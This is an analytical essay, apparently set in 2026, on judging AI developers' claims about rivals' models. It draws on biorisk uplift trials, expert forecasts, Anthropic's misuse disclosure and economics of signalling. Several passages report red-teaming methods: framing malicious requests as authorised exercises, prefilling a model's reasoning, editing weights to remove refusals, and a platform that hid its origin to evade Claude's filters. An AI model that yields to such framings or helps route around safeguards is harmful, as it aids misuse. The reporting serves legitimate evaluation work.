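Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI clearly didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would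 need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

The partial results favoured AI, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The true effect on a typical task was probably positive and modest.

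*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Both studies can be right, because answering a question correctly is only part of getting an experiment to work. But anyone who quotes the fourfold figure in a warning should make clear that it comes from a computer exercise.

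Both studies will probably understate what people can do with current models. In METR's post, one of the laboratory trial's researchers says that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. METR suggests a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. This works for closed models, whose developers can strengthen the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, but the post acknowledges that it doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse.

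No trial of that kind would have fitted into Z.ai's two-week delay. But if open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, a trial of today's best closed model with its filters off indicates what people will soon be able to do with models they can download. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, a gap about as long as that lag.

### Forecasts by experts

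Even a perfect trial wouldn't give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether anyone stops them. To get expert judgments of those factors, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers.

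The institute ran a second survey alongside the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results and the risk of a large outbreak, then asked them again once the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Righetti instead multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try, and how often an attack would become an epidemic.

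| Source | What the forecasters assumed | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No particular AI ability | 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI lets half of non-experts make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| Williams and colleagues | The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before they saw the trial's results | 0.3% |
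| Parry and colleagues | After they saw them | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Existing barriers to an attack | 0.15% |
| Righetti | AI coaches people in laboratory work and in planning | 1.0% |

The rows describe different events. Parry and colleagues counted accidents as well as attacks, and included outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Righetti counted only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, with a lower threshold of 10,000 deaths.

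Quoting 1.5 percent as the present risk would be a mistake. Most of the experts in the first survey thought AI wouldn't match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now 1.5 percent a year. Yet the second survey, taken after o3's result, still produced a median of 0.3 percent. The surveys had different respondents, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that the first group imagined a much more dangerous world when they imagined AI passing the test, and that passing the test turned out to be a poor sign of that world.

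The experts erred in the other direction too, by overestimating how many of the trial's participants would succeed. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected 12 percent to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent, and the virologists did worst, at 30 and 40 percent. Of the 65 people who answered the second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. That was a reasonable response, since the trial tested only one route to an attack and used models that were already going out of date.

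The forecasts behind all these medians differ enormously. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Righetti's 90 percent range for the risk with AI coaching is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 percent, somewhat lower than Righetti did.

Righetti's model is useful because it shows where people disagree. In it, AI coaching raises the number of people able to make a virus elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the newly able people are less likely to try. Righetti considers the evidence poor, and reports that experts disagree, about how many people could succeed in a laboratory and how many would want to cause an epidemic. Trials can help estimate how many could succeed, but estimating how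 many would want to cause an epidemic may require information that security agencies keep secret.

The model defines AI coaching partly by an imagined trial in which 10 percentage points more science graduates succeed at making a flu virus with AI help. In Active Site's trial, the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of that threshold. The comparison is rough, because Righetti's imagined trial lasts longer and covers a full procedure.

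In the first survey, strong safeguards lower the experts' estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. One safeguard requires the most capable models to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, which is impossible for a model whose weights are released. Another legally requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, which works whatever model the buyer used. The summary doesn't separate the two effects, so readers can't tell from it how much of the protection a rival's open release would remove.

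Forecasts can also differ because their questions are worded differently. In October 2025, the consensus forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7 percent chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That is about 1.7 percent a year, nearly six times the median expert's baseline. But the question also covers epidemics among animals and crops, so the two groups may agree about human epidemics.

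### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It believed it was the first company to publish such evidence about its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

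The first case began in May, when Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. Under the proposed project, a military institute would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

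In the second case, the filters limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about a different family of viruses in about an hour, and the filters let it through because the work aimed to weaken a virus. In the remaining two, the filters did little to hinder researchers working on toxins, because Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to stop beginners from making known weapons.

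Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could connect accounts, see the purpose of a project over weeks of messages, and warn governments and other AI companies. But Anthropic's filters missed much of this work, and it concluded that they can't infer a user's intent from technical questions that apply to both medicine and weapons. It now thinks it can safely offer Claude's strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. Detection also did little to keep the first group out. The users had other models to fall back on, and some reached Claude through services that store no messages, so Anthropic may have missed similar cases.

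The disclosure is weak evidence that anyone is building a weapon. Scientists who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines would produce many of the same records, and those in countries Anthropic doesn't serve have an ordinary reason to hide their location. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* makes the cases sound more alarming, and "blocked" fits the first case much better than the last three.

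The cases do support one part of the usual warning about rivals, that if a competitor's model will answer what Claude refuses, some users will switch to it instead of stopping. Anthropic doesn't name the other models, so the cases don't show whether any of them had open weights.

### Can written advice replace practice?

Experts disagree most about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by watching someone and trying it themselves. If a lack of this skill is the main obstacle, a chatbot won't help a beginner much, no matter how much information it has. Several results from the laboratory trial support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task. Laboratory robots don't yet remove the obstacle. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,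 they are not widespread, and even advanced laboratories usually need a person to help run them.

But the trial also gives reasons to doubt that hands-on skill was the main problem. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it depends on practice, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. The AI group struggled with a task that required choosing the right materials, on which the models often gave wrong answers. Better models could correct such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology already make fewer of them.

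The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. But participants could work on the tasks for only four hours a day, while an attacker could keep going for a year. Righetti estimates that about half of the remaining would-be attackers give up each time the length of the effort doubles, which would leave few after a year. Righetti cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which turned to a chemical weapon after failing several times to make biological ones.

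Findings about beginners don't necessarily apply to trained people, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. According to METR's post, the trial directly addressed only beginners, and trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run. The users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, so the best controlled evidence and the best evidence of real use concern different groups.

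### What should change a forecast

A warning that a rival's open-weight model will help beginners make biological weapons would become much more credible if a repeat of the trial, with 2026 models and no refusals, showed a gain of 10 to 15 percentage points. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said that a 20-point gain would roughly double their estimate of the risk. They didn't expect a gain that large soon, and their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 trial. If a trial with several hundred people in each group found no gain, that would be good reason to discount the warning, at least for models no better than those tested.

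Laboratory trials take too long to run for every release, but testers can more quickly remove the model's refusals and check whether it answers sensitive questions correctly. The warning deserves more weight if it does and no earlier open-weight model could, and less if older ones do equally well. Testers would need to make the same comparison separately for chemical weapons, because a model's biology scores don't show how well it handles chemistry.

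Evidence about intent could matter more than any of this. A confirmed plot in which someone seeking a weapon relied on a downloaded model would sharply raise the estimated risk of misuse, even if the plot failed. More reports of scientists evading a company's regional restrictions should raise it much less. Laws requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers should lower it, whichever company released the model.

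## How much weight to give a developer's statements about a competitor

Some of the people best able to judge GLM-5.3 work for Z.ai's competitors. Few outsiders have spent as long getting language models to write exploits as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who can also compare a new model with stronger ones. But their employers sell closed models and benefit if customers and officials decide that free ones are dangerous. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and The Next Web reports that it was defending a valuation of $852 billion around the time Brockman warned about open-weight models.

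People on the other side have financial stakes too. According to the Interconnects essay *GLM-5.3*, high scores on public benchmarks directly affect Z.ai's share price and help it raise capital. The online publication The State of AI pointed out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if everyone rented from five providers. If outsiders ignored everyone with a financial stake, they would have few experts left to consult.

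### Cheap talk and checkable claims

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out how much such talk can convey. Suppose the danger from a rival's model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A competitor knows the number, but outsiders don't. Outsiders want their response to match the danger, while the competitor wants it to be 0.1 higher. If outsiders believed the competitor's exact numbers, the competitor would add 0.1 to the truth. Outsiders would learn to subtract it, the competitor would add more, and soon outsiders could learn nothing from the numbers.

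A vaguer message can still be informative. Suppose the competitor can say only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3), and outsiders respond with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the competitor wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the danger is lower, it prefers to say "low", and if the danger is higher, it prefers "high", so it tells the truth. With this much bias, the competitor would not stay honest if it had a finer set of messages. If it wanted a response 0.25 or more above the truth, outsiders would learn nothing even from "low" and "high".

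In this example, the reassuring message is more precise, because "low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide. An outsider therefore learns more when a company concedes that a competitor's model poses little danger than when it warns that the danger is high.

A statement is better evidence when it comes with a sacrifice that a dishonest speaker would be less willing to make, which is the idea behind Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. A company that thought the model was harmless would have lost the same sales without preventing any harm, so the decision is some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, although the publicity was also worth something to the company.

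A claim that outsiders can check is also more informative, because a false one may embarrass the speaker. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a developer's model can build exploits. If nobody could check, a competitor might say that it can with a probability of 0.9 if this is true and 0.75 if it is false. Hearing the claim would then raise the outsiders' estimate only to 55 percent. If anyone could download the model and expose a false claim, the competitor might make a false claim with a probability of only 0.1. If it would still make a true claim with a probability of 0.9, hearing the claim would raise the estimate to 90 percent.

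### What happens when drug makers test rivals' drugs

Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's. Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs for *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and in 90 percent of the sponsored studies the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, so which drug won often depended on which company had paid for the trial.

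The companies could get these results without inventing data. Heres and colleagues pointed to the choice of doses, patients, statistical methods and wording for the conclusions. For example, a company can give the rival drug at an unhelpful dose and then accurately report that it did worse.

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) examined 319 head-to-head trials of many kinds of treatment. Industry funded 57 of the trials that aimed to show only that a treatment was no worse than its competitor, and 55 of those succeeded. Part of the pattern may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials they expect to win. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect. Industry-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely than others to report that a treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks of study quality didn't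 explain the difference.

A reader should expect a sponsored comparison to favour the sponsor, and should look for bias in the set-up before suspecting the figures. AI developers have even more freedom to shape comparisons than drug companies, which must register many trials in advance and answer to regulators. A developer can choose the benchmark, the time limit, the tools and the version of a rival's model to test.

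### Six questions

An outsider can ask these questions about any developer's statement, in this order:

1. Did the speaker test the model first?
2. Has the speaker published the methods?
3. Has an independent body got the same result?
4. Did the speaker test its own model in the same way?
5. Does the statement cost the speaker anything?
6. How have the speaker's earlier statements turned out?

The questions start with the claim and then turn to the speaker. The speaker's motives hardly matter if an independent body has reproduced the result. If nobody has tested the claim, readers have little to go on except the speaker's motives and record.

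Besides the statements about GLM-5.3, four others are useful to compare. In February 2025 Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse on a biological weapons safety test than any other model Anthropic had tested. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed the open letter defending open-weight models, and Anthropic published Amodei's reply.

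| Statement | Tested first? | Methods public? | Independent support | Same test on own model? | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | Yes | Partly | Good on capability | Yes on exploits, partly on safeguards | Small |
| Brockman on open-weight models | No test cited | No | Good on the lag, weak on harm | No | None for the warning, some for the admission |
| Z.ai on GLM-5.3 | Yes | Mostly | Good | Its own model | A two-week delay |
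| Amodei on DeepSeek | Yes | No | Partial | Yes, but no figures | Small |
| The July letter | No test cited | No | One case in July | No | Depends on the signer |
| Amodei's reply | No test cited | No | None | No | Some |
| CAISI on DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Partial | Has no model of its own | None |

#### Tests and published methods

Brockman could have cited tests of GLM-5.3, since Z.ai had published the model's scores and was already selling access, so OpenAI could have bought a subscription and tried it. His post mentions neither the published scores nor any trial by OpenAI, so his statement that the model would probably accelerate the threat is a forecast. AISI's estimate of a lag of 4 to 7 months supports his other statement, that open-weight models were only a few months behind.

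Z.ai published more about its methods than any of the others who commented on GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it removed each project's version history and blocked most websites for CyberGym so that the model couldn't look up the answer. For ExploitGym, it adjusted the time limits for each model's writing speed. On SWE-Marathon, a programming test, it removed some checks for cheating that it thought too broad and had a language model inspect the solutions. The ExploitGym figures cover 869 tasks, 29 fewer than the benchmark contains, and the card doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters here, since GLM-5.3's success rate is 12.1 percent of 869 tasks or 11.7 percent of 898. Any of these choices might have helped GLM-5.3, but because Z.ai disclosed them, a rival can rerun the tests with different ones.

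Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3. ExploitBench is a public benchmark, but Binary Exploitation is Anthropic's own, so they can't repeat that half of the comparison.

Amodei's remarks about DeepSeek gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Anthropic tested whether a model would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and Amodei said DeepSeek's had no blocks against doing so. Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested, how many questions it asked or how other models scored. But Amodei also said that DeepSeek's models were not yet dangerous in this way. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, this concession is more informative than the warning, because a competitor would want people to believe the opposite.

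#### Independent results

Cisco, the network equipment company, published a partial check on Amodei's claim at about the same time. Its researchers sent 50 harmful requests from a public collection to DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none of them. But OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked only 14 percent, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 4 percent. DeepSeek may well have been the worst, but not necessarily by much. Cisco's requests also covered many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's test was about biology.

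CAISI reported a much larger gap later that year. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents running on DeepSeek were also about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had planted.

CAISI sells no models, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests measured how often particular models obeyed particular requests. A reader can still accept those measurements, but they can't support a conclusion about all foreign AI.

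CAISI's 2026 work on GLM-5.2 is a good reason to trust those measurements, because CAISI also reported the Chinese model's strengths, such as its resistance to hijacking. An agency that tested models only to support the Secretary's message would have had little reason to publish them.

The same agency provides the best independent evidence on GLM-5.3. According to Kumari, Anthropic said its findings about the model's ability broadly matched CAISI's. CAISI had published 12 days earlier, so Anthropic would have risked a public contradiction if it had greatly exaggerated. But the agreement doesn't cover Anthropic's figures for how easily the model's safeguards fail.

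Commentators who seem independent may have ties to the developer. After Z.ai's announcement, Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said it was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. Wagner added that Chinese risk management was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so readers should be cautious about the praise. The claim that Z.ai was first is easier to trust, because a single earlier example would refute it.

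#### The same test for the speaker's own model

Anthropic ran its exploit tests on its own models and on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and reported that GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview. The comparison of safeguards is less even. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 refused a plain malicious request, but cooperated 64 percent of the time when researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, and 92 percent of the time when they wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning. After they edited its weights, it cooperated every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the editing cut refusals from more than 90 percent to about 2 or 3 percent.

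Fasano and colleagues were right that an attacker has an easier time with GLM-5.3, but their results don't show that Anthropic trains its models to refuse more reliably than Z.ai does. The 64 percent figure is the fairest one for comparing the companies' training, because anyone can describe a request as an authorised exercise to either company's model. Even in that comparison, Anthropic's filters would have helped Claude.

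Z.ai's comparison also has a gap, because its model card explains how it ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitGym but not where it got its figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If it copied them from the American companies, those two models may have run with different tools from the other three. But Z.ai came out behind on that test, so it had little to gain by choosing an unfair comparison.

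#### What a statement costs

The statements in Brockman's post differ in value. OpenAI loses nothing when he recommends Codex, its programming tool, or says that ChatGPT found 13 security problems on his own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. Much of his advice, such as working through known flaws and making security review part of development, is sound whichever company's tools a reader buys. The admission that OpenAI had "underestimated" its models is more valuable, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to doubt OpenAI's other safety assessments.

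Even that admission was less damaging than it seems, because the break-in and OpenAI's part in it were already public. Saying that a model's hacking skills exceeded expectations also advertises the model.

Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 also worked both against and for its own interests. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, delaying a release that many developers wanted, but it sold access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen note that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Saying that the model was too good at hacking for immediate release also promoted it to buyers as comparable to Mythos.

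Z.ai and Anthropic agree that GLM-5.3 is very capable, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Z.ai gains if its model looks strong and Anthropic gains if a rival's model looks dangerous. Their interests conflict over safeguards. Z.ai described several layers of protection, while Anthropic reported that they failed easily. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the security firm Irregular's offensive tasks, which helps to settle the dispute in Anthropic's favor.

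### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The letter defending open-weight models followed the launch of Kimi K3 and reports that the Trump administration might act against Chinese models. Its signers mainly made a policy argument, but they also made two factual claims. They wrote that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because outsiders can't see when those models fail, and that open weights let many teams find and fix flaws. They gave no test results for either claim.

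The most credible part of the letter is the signers' concession that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because it counts against their own case. The signatures vary in value as evidence that industry experts thought a ban unwise. Nvidia's is weak evidence, because the company has an interest in selling chips. OpenAI's and Google's are stronger, because both companies would benefit if Washington restricted foreign open-weight models, as The State of AI observed before either had signed. Both had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). However, both also publish some open-weight models and may have wanted to avoid looking protectionist.

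Brockman's warning came three weeks later, so it seems unlikely to have been part of an OpenAI campaign for a ban. A company can oppose banning open weights and still think that one release is dangerous.

The copy of the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 names, including Interconnects, which published the best-known argument that GLM-5.3 had done little visible harm. Readers should know this, but it doesn't refute the argument, which was about events anyone could look up.

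Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Willison (2026) notes that the company published Amodei's reply three days later. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Rejecting a policy that would help his own company goes mildly against his interests, so his statement deserves some belief.

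But in its reply, Anthropic also asks for tighter limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would slow the same rivals. Its third request, mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, would bind Anthropic as well. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so the rule would probably be less of a burden for it than for a competitor that doesn't. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but an outsider should judge them on their merits and give little weight to Anthropic's support.

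The two sides differ most over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws. Amodei's is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Both could be right about their own example. Amodei proposed that rigorous testing before release should decide such questions, but testing can measure only how much a model helps each side, not how quickly hospitals install fixes or how many criminals will try to attack them.

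### The speakers' records

Anthropic's April warning that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread has held up well. Amodei's guess in May about how far behind Chinese models were looks too high on the generous reading of GLM-5.3's results. If he had been exaggerating the threat from China, he would probably have guessed too low. But a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to overstate its lead, so the high guess isn't clear evidence of honesty.

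Z.ai has a good record on the one claim outsiders have checked closely, its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2. OpenAI has admitted misjudging its own models. That is a reason for caution about its other capability estimates, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would overestimate or underestimate a rival's models.

A single reputation for each company would be misleading, because a company can be reliable on one kind of claim and unreliable on another. Z.ai's accurate benchmark scores are weak evidence about its safeguards, and a company that measures exploits well may still be bad at predicting what criminals will do.

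### When a rival's release changes a developer's own duties

Some developers' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones, so a developer's statement about a rival can affect which safeguards its own policy requires.

OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to meet four conditions:

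- "rigorously confirm" that the risk has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "more protective".

The clause drew criticism when it appeared, and Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause was probably still in force when Brockman's post appeared in August.

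If OpenAI wanted to use GLM-5.3 as a reason to offer its hacking tools to more customers, it could cite Anthropic's report to show that a capable model was available with weak safeguards. But CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, so its release gives no reason to relax the safeguards on abilities that GLM-5.3 doesn't have.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would hardly constrain OpenAI here. Nobody monitors a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 or bans its users, so even a lightly monitored closed model would be more protective. The remaining constraint is the judgement that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI could argue that criminals already had GLM-5.3 and would gain little from easier access to a similar model. Each developer in a series can truthfully make that argument while the total danger keeps growing, as in the example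 of five successive releases.

OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the four conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and has not said who now signs off on capability assessments. Outsiders could easily verify only one of the conditions, the public acknowledgement. So far OpenAI does not appear to have loosened its requirements, since Brockman wrote that it was strengthening them after the July break-in.

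Anthropic has changed its own clause several times. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government to regulate.

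OpenAI's clause applies once a rival has released something, but the words "about to" in Anthropic's 2024 wording meant that a forecast could have been enough. Anthropic could have weakened its own protections before a competitor's dangerous model existed, because of a warning that the competitor would soon have one.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates the steps it will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Time reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Whether Anthropic must delay therefore depends partly on how far behind its rivals are. In May, Amodei guessed that other AI labs were only one to three months behind, which implied that Anthropic's lead was small and so weakens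 the case for a delay under that promise. Amodei may have been sincere, but Anthropic's stake in the size of the lag is a reason to prefer AISI's or CAISI's estimate of it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a more general condition. In the February 2025 version, the company explained that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Because this condition doesn't require a specific release by a specific rival, a general complaint that competitors are careless could support relaxing a safeguard, whereas OpenAI would need to confirm such a release.

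When a developer warns that a competitor's model lacks safeguards, outsiders should watch what the developer does with its own safeguards. Tightening them lends the warning some weight, because the developer gives something up by doing so. If the developer instead cites the competitor as a reason to loosen them, outsiders should ask for independent confirmation of the claim before they accept the change.

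### Dismissing a warning as marketing, or trusting the experts

Developers have a marketing motive to warn about competitors, but that doesn't make a warning false, since companies also have a motive to publicise true things. If Anthropic would have called GLM-5.3 dangerous whether or not it was, the statement shouldn't change an outsider's opinion in either direction. Someone who concluded from Anthropic's motives that GLM-5.3 was harmless would have to ignore CAISI, which had already found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

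The opposite rule, to trust the experts, fails partly because the experts disagree. Amodei and the companies that signed the July letter all know a lot about AI, and they drew opposite conclusions about defenders. Experts also go beyond their expertise. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic know what it takes to get an exploit out of a model, but predicting an acceleration in attacks requires knowing what criminals want, what they can afford and which victims have been slow to patch. A specialist in exploits could easily have missed that cheap DeepSeek models appealed to attackers in the autumn.

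An expert with a stake in the matter is most useful when their claim is specific enough for others to test. For example, Fasano and colleagues got a $20 exploit from GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic identified one of the two flaws as CVE-2026-11645, in Chrome, and anyone can download the model, so a security company or university could repeat the experiment in a closed laboratory within days.

Suppose a sceptic gives Anthropic's word no weight and starts from even odds that its claim is true. An independent team tries to reproduce the exploit, with an 80 percent chance of success if the claim is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Success would raise the sceptic's estimate to 94 percent, and failure would lower it to 17 percent. The sceptic never has to trust Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied the model, the flaw and the time needed, without which the team might have searched for months. Nobody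 could have tested Amodei's remark about DeepSeek this way.

The independent team should also record how much help the model needed, since the 20 minutes of human attention in Anthropic's test came from a specialist. If ordinary programmers had to spend several days helping the model, the exploit would still be real, but the claim that such models let less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks would be much weaker.
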